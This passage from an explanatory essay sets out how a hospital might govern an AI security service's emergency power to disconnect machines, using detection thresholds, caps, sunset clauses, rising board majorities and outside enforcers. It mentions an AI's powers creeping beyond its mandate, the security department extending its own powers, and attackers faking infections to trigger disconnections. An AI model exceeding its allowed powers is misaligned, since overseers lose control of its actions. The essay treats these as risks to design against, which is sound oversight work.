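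A lot depends on the threshold. In the hospital with 2,000 machines, the service correctly flags 95 percent of infected machines and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones, so it flags about 20 on a day without any infection. If the threshold for automatic disconnection is ten flagged machines, the service exceeds it every day, and the emergency power becomes permanent without any change to the mandate's wording. A threshold of 100 avoids this, but the service then doesn't act until about 85 machines are infected. A threshold of 40 requires about 21 real infections, which may be a reasonable compromise. An attacker who knows the threshold can still trigger the disconnections by faking infections.

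The terms "narrow" and "reversible" also need care, because an action that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm on a ward, and a thousand small disconnections can close a hospital even if each is within the rules. The agreement therefore needs a cap on the total as well as a limit on each action. After every attack, somebody will want to add to the list of approved actions. If those additions have no expiry date, approval in advance also lets the mandate creep, though more slowly.

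### Rules for the hospital and people to enforce them

The hospital could adopt a version of each proposal. Its board has 12 members, and the figures are suggestions.

| Proposal | Rule for the security service | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Any wider power ends after 30 days, and the accounts that the service uses for it stop working at the same hour | The teams that run the other systems, because they issue the accounts |
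| Rising majorities | Seven members must vote for the first extension, eight for the second, nine for the third and ten for any later one | The regional health authority, which would refuse to sign with its key until it had a record of the vote |
| Open rule-breaking | A technician who exceeds a limit reports it by noon the next day, and a panel approves or rejects the act within a week | A panel from outside the security department, with a member chosen by the staff |
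| Approval in advance | Once it has flagged 40 machines, the service may disconnect office computers for an hour each, up to 200 a night | The network equipment for the cap, and an outside auditor for the list and the threshold |

The sunset rule is the easiest to enforce because the accounts stop working on the expiry date, without anyone needing the courage to revoke them. When a power expires, the service must keep protecting the hospital but return to its old mandate, with a technician approving each disconnection. The board should hold the renewal vote a week before the expiry date, which should fall on a working day so that a technician is ready to take over. If the security department also controls the other systems' accounts, it can extend its own powers, so the hospital needs the authority's key here too.

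To avoid the British pattern, the board could require evidence before each vote to extend the power. Somebody outside the security department would count how many infections would have spread if the service had waited for approval, and without that count the power would lapse. The board would also have to say in the first month what result would persuade it to stop renewing the power. Otherwise, the head of security could use any result to argue for renewal, by saying that the power worked if the month was quiet and that it was needed if the month was busy.

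Rising majorities may do little on a board whose members usually agree. They would matter more if three of the 12 seats belonged to people burdened by the extended powers, such as representatives of patients and staff. Those three could block any extension from the fourth vote onwards. The board could still abolish the rule by a simple majority, so the thresholds need to be in the agreement with the regional authority, which the hospital can't change alone. An authority frightened of an attack may not insist on them. It is also responsible for other hospitals, and may prefer a hospital whose AI has too many powers to one that spreads a computer infection to its neighbours.

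The open reporting rule needs to protect the technician. If every rejected act leads to dismissal, people will hide what they did. Some rejected acts still need consequences, or technicians will soon ignore the limit. The panel could ask whether the technician had good reason to act, given what was known at the time, and whether the report was prompt and complete. Several approved reports of the same kind would suggest that the hospital should add the action to its pre-approved list, with its own expiry date, or fix whatever keeps causing the problem.
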